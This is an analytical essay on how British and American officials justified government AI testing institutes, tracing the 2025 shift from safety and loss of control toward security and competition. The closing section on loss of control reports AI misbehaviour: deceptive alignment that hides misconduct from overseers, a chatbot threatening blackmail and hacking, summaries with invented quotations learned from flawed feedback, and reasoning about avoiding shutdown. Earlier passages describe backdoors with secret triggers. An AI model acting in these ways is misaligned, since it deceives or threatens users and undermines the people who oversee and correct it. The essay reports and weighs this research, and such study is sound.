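# How Governments Justified AI Testing Institutes in 2025: From Catastrophic Risk to National Security and Competition

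## The institutes and the case made for them before 2025

Government AI testing institutes examine the most capable AI models and report their findings to officials and the models' developers. Britain launched the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and the United States announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025, when the British body became the AI Security Institute in February and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. "UK AISI" refers to the British institute under either name, and "US AISI" refers to the American institute up to June 2025.

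The reasons for having the institutes changed along with their names. In 2023 ministers spoke of weapons, harm to society and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and people cannot correct or stop it. By 2025 they spoke mostly of criminals, hostile states and economic growth. Whether the newer reasons rest on better evidence than the older ones depends partly on the institutes' daily work and on how much their founders claimed for them at the start.

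### What a testing institute does

The institutes mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which private companies build. A company may give an institute access to a model before releasing it to the public, so that the institute can warn of problems while there is still time to act. Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. An institute can test such an open-weight model without asking the developer.

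The staff then tested the model. Capability tests use tasks to measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, whether or not anybody has ever used it to do harm. Safeguard tests attack the training and filters that should make a model refuse dangerous requests. The UK government planned both kinds of test in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for UK AISI. Its planned attacks on safeguards ranged from automated attempts on a whole system to close study of a single safeguard.

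Finally, the institute reports to the company, which may fix the problems the testers found, and to the rest of government. It cannot stop a release. The British government stated in its institute's founding paper that the institute would not regulate, declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The government also conceded that evaluators sometimes underestimate a model's abilities, which means that a low score does not prove a model harmless.

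The institutes' access to models before release depends on the companies' goodwill. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the governments and companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for national security, safety and societal risks. In August 2024 US AISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These set up a framework for giving it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and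 Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements, which were memoranda of understanding, as not legally binding.

Thurnherr (2025) warned in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that, under this arrangement, companies may withhold information that no law compels them to share. Withholding does more damage when an institute does not know what to ask for. Companies that fear leaks of their trade secrets have a further reason to hold back. The institutes therefore have an interest in keeping the companies' trust by being discreet about what they find.

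### Britain's reasons in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the British institute at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he first warned about misuse. He said AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and criminals, including with cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then described loss of control over AI as one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told listeners not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious if it did, and because many AI developers had warned of it.

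Even in the speech that founded the institute, Sunak made a weaker case for the likelihood of loss of control than for that of misuse. His case for loss of control rested on expert judgement and the size of the possible harm. He had more official support on misuse, because the government published its analysis of AI risks that day, along with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. That assessment was still a forecast, though, and Sunak used the same conditional language about weapons and terrorism as about superintelligence, saying that AI "could" do these things.

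The founding paper, which the UK government presented to Parliament in November, named four areas for early tests:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help malicious people, in fields such as hacking, biology, chemistry and mass disinformation;
- effects on society, among them biased outputs, loss of privacy, psychological harm and damage to trust in institutions;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how well their safeguards resist attack;
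- loss of control, which the testers would approach by measuring whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene.

The government gave examples that had already happened for only one of the paper's three broad dangers, harm to society. These included chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions or given biased advice. For weapons and cyberattacks, it described what AI could do. On loss of control, it said only that "some experts are concerned". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, admitted in her foreword that some of the risks were contentious, and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously.

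Security officials were involved before the institute existed. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. The Taskforce's advisory board, introduced that September, included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as well as the Deputy National Security Adviser and the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Its members also included a practising family doctor. The board later advised the new institute.

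National security was also always the strongest argument for having a government institute test AI models when companies already tested their own. Sunak argued that companies in a race with one another should not mark their own homework, and that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". The first argument applies to any kind of harm, but a university or an independent auditor could provide that outside check about as well as a ministry could. The second applies only where the tester needs secret knowledge, such as how weapons work, and there a government body has no real substitute.

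### The American institute and TRAINS

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. The Commerce Department's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), described the institute's purpose broadly as leadership on "AI safety and trust". The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to study emerging risks.

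Its priorities soon became more specific. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, presented its plan on 11 June 2024 in slides that NIST published together with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). US AISI would give the government a new ability to test frontier models directly, focusing first on capabilities that could threaten national security. The plan also included research on how models work internally and guidance on detecting synthetic content.

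The National Security Memorandum on AI, which the U.S. government issued on 24 October 2024, turned that focus into instructions. It made US AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and gave it 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to examine whether the models could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
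- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the building and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

The last two of these come close to the British idea of loss of control, but the memorandum lists them as threats to national security. Under the memorandum, the institute also had to address, as appropriate, risks to civil rights, privacy and freedom of expression. In October 2024, an American security mandate still covered both autonomous AI and harm to society.

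Other agencies took on the classified work, with the National Security Agency due to build secret tests of models' offensive cyber abilities and the Department of Energy in charge of nuclear risk. Agencies had to send their test results to US AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The institute was to report to the President at least once a year on what its assessments found, whether the fixes worked and whether the test methods were good enough.

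On 20 November 2024 the institute brought these agencies together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department with the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health. US AISI chaired the taskforce. The members were to develop tests and assess risks together in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Their stated political aim was to maintain American leadership in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation.

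NIST made this announcement as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The Biden administration evidently saw no conflict between a national security taskforce and a safety institute. The Trump administration kept the taskforce under CAISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Three arguments for an institute

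Governments have used three main arguments for these bodies. The safety argument is that AI could cause severe harm, whether through loss of control or in some other way. The security argument is about the tools that AI gives hostile people or states. The competitiveness argument is that these bodies help the economy grow or help a country lead its rivals in AI.

The safety and security arguments overlap heavily. Both justify testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. But the safety argument also covers accidents and systems that cause harm without a hostile person behind them, which the security argument, strictly applied, does not. The terms used in 2023 obscure this difference. The UK government's founding paper for the institute defined AI safety as the prevention of harm from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", so weapons and cybercrime counted as safety matters.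 It defined AI security much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack and theft. The institute's 2025 name uses "security" in a wider sense, and much of what it covers is work the government had called "safety" fifteen months earlier.

Competitiveness was a supporting argument before 2025. Sunak said that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment to Britain, and the founding paper promised that safer systems would lead to wider adoption. Kelly argued in slides that safety produces trust, trust gives people the confidence to adopt AI, and adoption speeds up innovation. Because this reasoning made growth a result of safety, a government that doubted the danger would have had less reason to expect the growth.

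### What a full justification has to show

Danger alone does not justify a testing institute. A complete case, whichever argument it belongs to, has to establish five things:

1. The danger is possible. There is a believable route from an AI model to the harm, such as advice that removes an obstacle which now stops people from making a weapon.
2. Models have the capability that this route needs, or will have it soon.
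3. Someone or something would cause the harm. For misuse this means a person or state with the motive and the other necessary means. For loss of control it means a system that tends to act against its operators, as well as being able to.
4. The harm would be bad enough to matter, given how many people it would affect and whether they could recover.
5. An institute's testing reduces the danger. The results have to be accurate and early, somebody has to act on them, and the outcome has to be better than the companies would have achieved alone.

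The institutes' tests mainly measure capability. A high score on a hacking test shows what a model can do, but not whether any criminal will use it that way. The British plans of 2023 largely assumed that attackers exist. That is reasonable for cybercrime, where they plainly do, but less obviously so for biological weapons, where few groups have both the wish and the skill. The founding paper proposed studying a model's "tendencies" as well as its abilities only for loss of control, since in that case the model itself would have to cause the harm.

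The early safety argument was strongest on the severity of the possible harm, and Sunak relied almost entirely on severity when he spoke of losing control. Such an argument is hard to refute, because a large enough harm can outweigh any doubt about its likelihood. For the same reason, it gives little help in choosing between dangers. The government replied that an institute could investigate them. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise", and Sunak asked how ministers could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. That lack of understanding is a fair reason to fund tests, but a weaker reason to assume in advance what they will show.

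The founders said least about whether testing would make anyone safer. The British government hoped for better-informed decisions and an early warning system, but cautioned in the same paper that there may be fundamental limits to how well evaluations can assess risk. The US government asked for evidence in the yearly report on whether fixes had worked, but that report was for the President and other agencies. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model or fix one.

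### The changes of 2025

Meyer (2025) reported the events of January and February in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, and NIST dates the American institute's name change to June.

- January 2025: President Donald Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI soon after he returns to office.
- The week of 10 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells the AI Action Summit in Paris that he has come to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety. The United States and Britain decline to sign the summit's declaration.
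- 13 February 2025: The British government renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, re-establishes US AISI as CAISI.

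## The reasons ministers gave in 2025

The US and British governments gave most of their reasons for the change in five official texts from February to July 2025. Vice President JD Vance spoke first, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February (transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign a non-binding pledge there on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which more than 60 countries backed, according to Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit* (2025).

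Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, the official date of the change. The UK government published the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* the same day. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) explained the change again in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology.

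Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that US AISI would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives his reasons and the new institute's tasks. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July under the names of three of President Trump's advisers, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser. The plan covers the whole federal government and gives CAISI a role in eleven of its thirty sections.

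| Text | Dangers named | Who causes them | Evidence cited | Put out of scope | Benefit promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech, 11 February, Roll Call transcript | Excessive regulation; political bias and censorship; theft and hostile use of AI | Regulators, large companies, authoritarian regimes | Anecdotes; one figure, on AI spending in 2028 | Safety as the main subject, though not "all concerns" | Jobs, higher wages, an American lead |
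| Press release, 14 February, UK government | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | People who misuse AI | None | Bias and freedom of speech | Public confidence, wider use of AI, growth |
| Letter, 24 February, Kyle | The same, plus risks from the models themselves | People who misuse AI, and possibly the models | An "upward trend" with no figure; the International AI Safety Report | Bias and freedom of speech, which other programmes cover | The chance to use AI's potential |
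| Statement, 3 June, U.S. Department of Commerce | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; backdoors and foreign influence; foreign regulation | Adversaries and foreign governments; for weapons and cyberattacks, nobody in particular | None | "Censorship and regulations" | Innovation, national security, dominance in standards |
| Action Plan, 23 July, White House | Cyberattacks and weapons; flaws in rivals' models; theft; system failures; "unforeseen risks" | Foreign adversaries, malicious people, failing systems | None in the section on frontier models | Misinformation, diversity and climate change in NIST's risk guidance | Global dominance in AI, jobs, scientific discovery |

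### Danger from people and danger from the models

Every example in the British press release involves criminals or attackers using AI to develop weapons, break into computers, commit fraud or make images of child abuse. Kyle promised in it to protect citizens from those who would turn AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The release also mentions "the risks posed by frontier AI", a phrase broad enough to cover a model that acts against its operators, but it never describes such a model. In November 2023, the government had made loss of control one of the institute's four areas for early tests.

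Ten days later Kyle put it back. Near the end of his letter to Onwurah he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that it warned that without people to direct and check AI systems, risks might also come "from the models themselves". He conceded that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks but said the country could not risk ignoring them. His written statement to Parliament the same day, which UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces, repeats the warning and adds that the institute is "critical to this mission".

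The government did not explain the difference. The press release may have been written for a wide readership, whereas Onwurah's committee scrutinises the department and was likely to ask what had happened to the old remit. Kyle ranked the dangers much as Rishi Sunak had in 2023. Sunak had also put criminals and terrorists first and treated loss of control as remote. Kyle presented it as a future risk, after the security risks of today. But loss of control had gone from being one of four named areas of work to a paragraph at the end of a letter.

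Vance attributed the danger of AI entirely to the people who use it. He closed his speech by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held the day before. He called the sabre "dangerous in the wrong hands" and a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison leaves out the possibility of an AI system acting against its owner, because a sabre does nothing by itself.

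Vance also gave listeners a reason to distrust people who ask for safety rules. He said established companies are often the ones that demand regulation most aggressively, and that governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That may be a fair question about a company's motives, but answering it does little to establish whether the danger is real. Vance never argued that the experts who fear loss of control are mistaken. He allowed that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window" but said that "focus matters". He did not mention the American institute. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, praised the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

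### Backdoors in, loss of control out

In June, Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks: writing security guidelines and helping industry draft voluntary standards; making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of their models; comparing American and rival systems; looking for weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' systems; coordinating with other agencies; and defending American companies against foreign regulation. The list omits loss of control, as well as the tests for autonomous malicious behaviour and automated model-building that the National Security Memorandum had asked of US AISI in 2024. However, the list is open-ended, so CAISI could still run those tests. Lutnick also wrote of finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in American and foreign systems, which, on a generous reading, could cover a model that misbehaves by itself.

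CAISI's list of tasks explicitly included assessing the risks of using adversaries' AI systems, among them "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that somebody plants in a system so that they can later gain access to it or make it misbehave, usually with a secret trigger. To the user, a backdoor and a loss of control could look much the same, because in either case the model could behave well in ordinary use and then, under some condition, act against the user.

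A backdoor is planted by someone with a motive, such as a foreign developer or an intelligence service, while loss of control requires only that a system acquire the wrong tendencies in training. Lutnick's mandate therefore covers covert misbehaviour by a model when a rival state is the suspect, but does not mention the same behaviour in an American model that nobody has tampered with. Lutnick offered no evidence of a backdoor in any Chinese model and called the danger a "possibility", so he cannot have included backdoors and left out loss of control because a backdoor had already been found.

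The Action Plan repeated the task seven weeks later and widened it to "critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy". It also asked for the research that would be needed to deal with loss of control. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a section on three technical fields:

- interpretability, which tries to explain why a model produces a given output;
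- control, which aims to keep a system within the limits its operators set;
- robustness, which aims to make a model resist inputs designed to mislead it.

The plan proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Pentagon, lead a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things.

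The White House justified this research by the needs of the armed forces. According to the plan, technologists often cannot explain a model's output, so they find it hard to predict what a system will do. That makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake, so the government cannot yet use it fully. The safety argument has the same two premises, but its conclusion is that people cannot be sure a powerful system will obey them. The admission that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" supports both conclusions equally.

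Two more passages in the plan could cover harm without a hostile actor. The introduction includes a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". A section on incident response calls for agencies to prepare for AI system failures so that essential services recover quickly, and gives CAISI a part in writing the standards. The US government therefore changed its stated reasons more than its research programme. It stopped naming loss of control as a danger but kept much of the related technical work on its list under another heading.

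### The evidence the ministers cited

The British press release cites no incident, test result or study for any of the dangers it lists. The government said the institute would collect the evidence to build "a scientific basis" for policy. Press releases seldom cite sources, and police and intelligence services knew of these threats long before AI. Still, the release does not refer to any document comparable to the risk analysis and intelligence assessment that accompanied Sunak's speech in 2023.

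Kyle's letter comes closer to an argument from evidence. He told Onwurah that there had been "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security, but he gave no figure or test that she could have used to check the claim. That period began in August 2023, about two months before the institute's launch, so the institute's own tests could not have covered all of it unless Kyle was counting the work of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The claim may well have been correct, but it concerns only capability, one of the five things a full justification has to establish.

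Kyle's written statement to Parliament omits the sentence about the trend, although he promised to place a copy of the letter in the libraries of both Houses. The two texts are otherwise consistent. In the letter he said that a security risk is a security risk "no matter where it comes from", and he instructed the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. In the statement he made the same point after praising American companies for taking security seriously. He did not name China in either text, though it was clearly under discussion at the time. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* opens with the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI can advance.

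The International AI Safety Report is the only outside report cited in the five texts as evidence for a danger. Kyle cited it for the risk that comes from models themselves, which his press release had left out. For weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, he cited only the unquantified trend. The report's support is limited, since in Kyle's summary it offers expert judgement that governments should "consider the possibility" of such risks. But ministers gave even less evidence for the security argument in these texts.

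The American texts also rely on assertion. Lutnick's statement contains no data. Vance gave examples: image generators that had shown George Washington as black, authoritarian governments that used AI for surveillance and propaganda, and small firms that had blocked European users to avoid the cost of the EU's privacy law. His only number concerned investment rather than any danger. He said an estimated $700 billion would go into AI in 2028, and over half of it would probably go to the United States.

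The Action Plan said that the most powerful AI systems "may" pose new national security risks "in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. That part of the plan has no footnotes. The plan also made an argument that the other four texts lack. Because the United States leads in AI, its adversaries will probably soon have the same dangerous capabilities as American frontier models. This gives the government a security reason to test American models without casting suspicion on American companies. The argument depends on the size of the lead, because a rival only a few months behind leaves the government little time to act on what it learns. It is also a forecast, as Sunak's warnings were in 2023.

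### "Demonstrable risks"

The phrase "demonstrable risks", which came to stand for the new American approach, appears once in Lutnick's statement. In its unclassified tests of capabilities that "may pose risks to national security", CAISI was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Commerce Department did not define the term. It could mean a risk already demonstrated, for instance through a recorded attack, or one that testers can demonstrate in a laboratory. Under the first meaning, the department would have had to show that AI had contributed to chemical or biological weapons, and the statement offers no evidence of this. Under the second, a test of whether a model deceives its operators could qualify, as could a test of whether it can write malicious code. The examples are fields of work and do not settle which meaning Lutnick intended.

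In his statement, the phrase applies to only one of CAISI's six tasks. The search for backdoors, the comparison with rivals and the defence of American companies against foreign rules have no such condition, and for backdoors CAISI is to look into a "possibility".

Neither Vance nor the British ministers used the phrase "demonstrable risks", and it does not appear in the Action Plan, where the White House wrote more openly of "novel" risks in the near future. The institute has kept it, however. In 2026 the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the mission statement that NIST publishes for it repeats the sentence on demonstrable risks, with "SI" in place of "AI". Although the new name refers to machines more capable than people, the examples are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include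 losing control of such machines.

### Bias and free speech

The exclusion of bias was the most concrete change in the British texts. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the press release. Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, though he cited no survey, and that other parts of his department were already working on bias. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption.

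Kyle presented this as a division of labour, not a decision that biased AI was harmless, but it did narrow the remit set out in the institute's founding paper. In 2023 bias had come under the tests for effects on society, the only danger for which the government could point to harm that had already happened. Removing bias would have been an odd choice if the aim in 2025 had been to keep the dangers with the best record of actual cases. The government said it was keeping the "most serious" risks but did not say how it had ranked them. Nor did Kyle explain what would happen to the testing for psychological harm or loss of trust in institutions, which had been in the same area and are not obviously matters of bias or free speech.

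The Trump administration, by contrast, made political bias a concern of its own. Vance promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' speech. In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's voluntary guidance on handling AI risks. It also told federal buyers to deal only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". In the same section, it asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI later evaluated several of DeepSeek's models. The institute's work therefore still included examining what models tell people about politics, but now for Chinese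 models and as a question of foreign influence.

Lutnick went furthest, claiming that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, even though he made it the main reason for CAISI's tests in the same statement. He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators, but it is hard to tell which standards he meant, since US AISI had no power to impose any on a company. He gave no example of a product that the institute had censored or delayed.

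Kyle said Britain could not seize the opportunity of AI without mitigating its risks, much as Elizabeth Kelly had argued for US AISI in 2024. Vance, by contrast, expected growth to come from lighter regulation, so in his view safety rules were more likely to delay the benefits of AI than to produce them.

### Whether anything changed

The British government presented its approach as both a change and a continuation on the same day. It opened its press release by saying that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of its approach to AI "from today", and later called the change a "reset". Yet Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". By 24 February the government had settled on continuity. In the written statement, it said that security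 "will continue to be" a driving principle and that the new name reflects the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Kyle also said, in a news video by Brooksl, that he was renaming the institute because he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

The 2023 founding paper partly supports this, since tests for hacking, biology and chemistry came first on its list. But "always" is too strong, because the same list included effects on society and loss of control, with no indication that they mattered less. Kyle's wording in the written statement was more careful than Hogarth's. He said the team's work "doesn't centre on" bias or free speech, which can be true of an institute that did some work on them.

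*UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, presented the change as an expansion, in which the institute was moving beyond the more existential risks to watch for fraud and child sexual abuse as well. That fits the new criminal misuse team, which the institute was to run jointly with the Home Office, but it fits the earlier history less well, since the institute had never confined itself to existential risks.

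The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies, saw a different change. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security (Khlaaf, 2025). She argued that this use itself threatens security, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. She partly welcomed the announcement because she hoped the British institute would investigate these risks, but she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear systems for military use before they were ready.

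The British press release only partly supports this reading. It describes the defence partnership as a way to assess risks from frontier AI and does not mention military use of the models. Khlaaf's description better fits the American Action Plan, published five months later, in which the White House openly justified research on AI's reliability by its wish to use AI in defence. Her call for testers insulated from industry partnerships was better supported. The press release that introduced the AI Security Institute also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute examines, on the use of AI in public services and scientific research. A separate team in the department, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated the agreement, but it still gave the minister responsible for the institute a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a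 company the institute tests.

Observers also disagreed about the American change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed it. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the group, quotes its president, Brad Carson, describing the new centre as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson based this on CAISI's attention to security weaknesses, model evaluation and the risks of both American and foreign models, and he asked lawmakers to give it enough money and authority. Because his group wanted the institute to survive, it had reason to stress what a sceptical administration had kept. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, read the same announcement as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to an approach that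 puts innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all".

Carvao and Carson each described part of the June mandate. CAISI remained the main contact for AI companies and kept the voluntary agreements, the tests for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the TRAINS Taskforce, which continued to grow. It lost the instruction to test for autonomous malicious behaviour and the duty to address risks to civil rights, privacy and freedom of expression. It gained work that has little to do with severe harm, such as reporting on the state of international competition, tracking the adoption of foreign systems, resisting foreign regulation and seeking American "dominance" in technical standards. Carvao's "above all" is too strong because the institute still had to test for weapons risks, and Carson's "core mission" leaves out tasks that change the institute's purpose. Companies that submit models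 to CAISI may notice little change in the tests, but the institute no longer has a written instruction to find out whether AI systems can escape human control.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects the national bodies, also changed its name, and NIST now refers to it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Under the new name, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems, and the British and American institutes have continued to run joint tests. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as those two institutes did, but did not replace it with "security" or "innovation". The members agreed on a name that describes how they work, which lets each government give its own reason for the work.

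## The evidence on loss of control

The warning in Kyle's letter to Chi Onwurah about danger "from the models themselves" came from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Ninety-six experts contributed to the report under Yoshua Bengio, and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD chose its advisory panel. Staff of the British institute served on the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Kyle and the French minister Clara Chappaz wrote in a foreword that "safety brings trust". The report came out in January 2025, a few weeks before Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name.

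### What counts as losing control

The experts defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. Loss of control means that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system that misbehaves until somebody switches it off does not meet this definition.

People can lose control of AI systems even when no system resists them. They may hand decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to check, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition gives companies and governments a reason to delegate more than they would like. The experts called this passive loss of control and noted that it has received very little study. Most of the debate, and nearly all the testing, concerns active loss of control, where a system hides what it is doing or makes itself hard to shut down.

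*The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), a research report, found no definition of loss of control in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries that was clear and common enough to act on widely. Lawmakers used the term anyway, and California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk, and a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy evaluate its likelihood. Loss of control entered legal texts in the same year that British and American ministers gave it less room in their speeches.

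### The argument, premise by premise

The case for taking active loss of control seriously needs five premises:

1. AI systems will gain the abilities they would need to escape human control.
2. At least one such system will use those abilities against its operators' wishes.
3. The operators will fail to notice or stop it in time.
4. The harm would be great enough to justify preparing for it.
5. Preparation has to start before the danger is plain.

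Bengio's experts treated the first two as the main conditions. For the first, they listed ten relevant abilities that researchers have proposed, including planning and acting alone, deception, persuasion, hacking, self-copying and building other AI systems. Nobody knows which combination would be enough for a system to escape human control. That also depends on what the system can reach, such as critical infrastructure, and on the safeguards around it. With better oversight, a system would need greater abilities to escape control, and AI may itself help people oversee other AI. The experts could not rule out systems gaining sufficient abilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but thought this unlikely if progress is slower.

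The second premise is harder to support, because a system that could escape control might not do so. It might escape because a person tells it to. Some AI researchers have argued that humanity should give way to superior machines, and one motivated person might be enough to cause a loss of control if safeguards were weak. There is little evidence about how many people would try. This scenario fits the security argument about as well as the safety argument, since someone would be causing the harm deliberately.

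The other possibility is misalignment, a system's tendency to act in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. Mild cases are common. An early version of one leading chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and hack him. Researchers have traced such behaviour to two main causes. Goal misspecification happens when people reward the wrong thing. In one study, people judged a system's text summaries under time pressure, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. Goal misgeneralisation happens when the feedback is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers rewarded a simple system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system went to the old place and ignored the coin. The experts found little evidence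 that misgeneralisation is a major problem in today's general-purpose models.

A chatbot that makes threats is far from an AI that nobody can stop. The argument for loss of control connects the two through deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well only as long as it would be caught misbehaving. The experts compared it to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa when its owner is at home. A system that can tell when people are watching could, in principle, learn to do the same in training. Researchers have studied deceptive alignment mainly in settings built for the purpose, and there is little evidence about how often it would arise by itself. Some experiments suggest that standard safety techniques cannot easily detect or remove it once it is there.

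Some researchers add a mathematical argument. In its simplest form, suppose a system would reach its goal with probability *p* if left alone, and an overseer stops it with probability *q*. Its chance of success is then *p*(1 − *q*), which is lower than *p* whenever the overseer might step in. This holds for almost any goal, including harmless ones like fetching coffee, so a capable system with the wrong goal would usually have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it had no hostility to people.

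The experts accepted the intuition but saw two serious weaknesses in the mathematical models behind it. Some of the key models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. Many also rely on the idea that an AI system has "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in a language model. The mathematics explains why a badly trained system might resist control, but not how likely training is to produce one.

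Evidence on whether misalignment will become easier or harder to fix is mixed too. People find it harder to judge a system's work as tasks get more complex, and more capable systems are sometimes better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback used to train them. But training on human feedback has greatly reduced offensive outputs, and AI tools already help people give that feedback faster and more accurately.

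For the third premise, the experts mostly pointed to competition, which can push companies or countries to accept more risk and do less to keep systems under control. On severity, they reported that some researchers think loss of control could lead to human extinction, and that several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. The earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cautions, however, that this statement does not explicitly mention loss of control. The experts also noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Researchers have described how loss of control could lead to catastrophe only in general terms.

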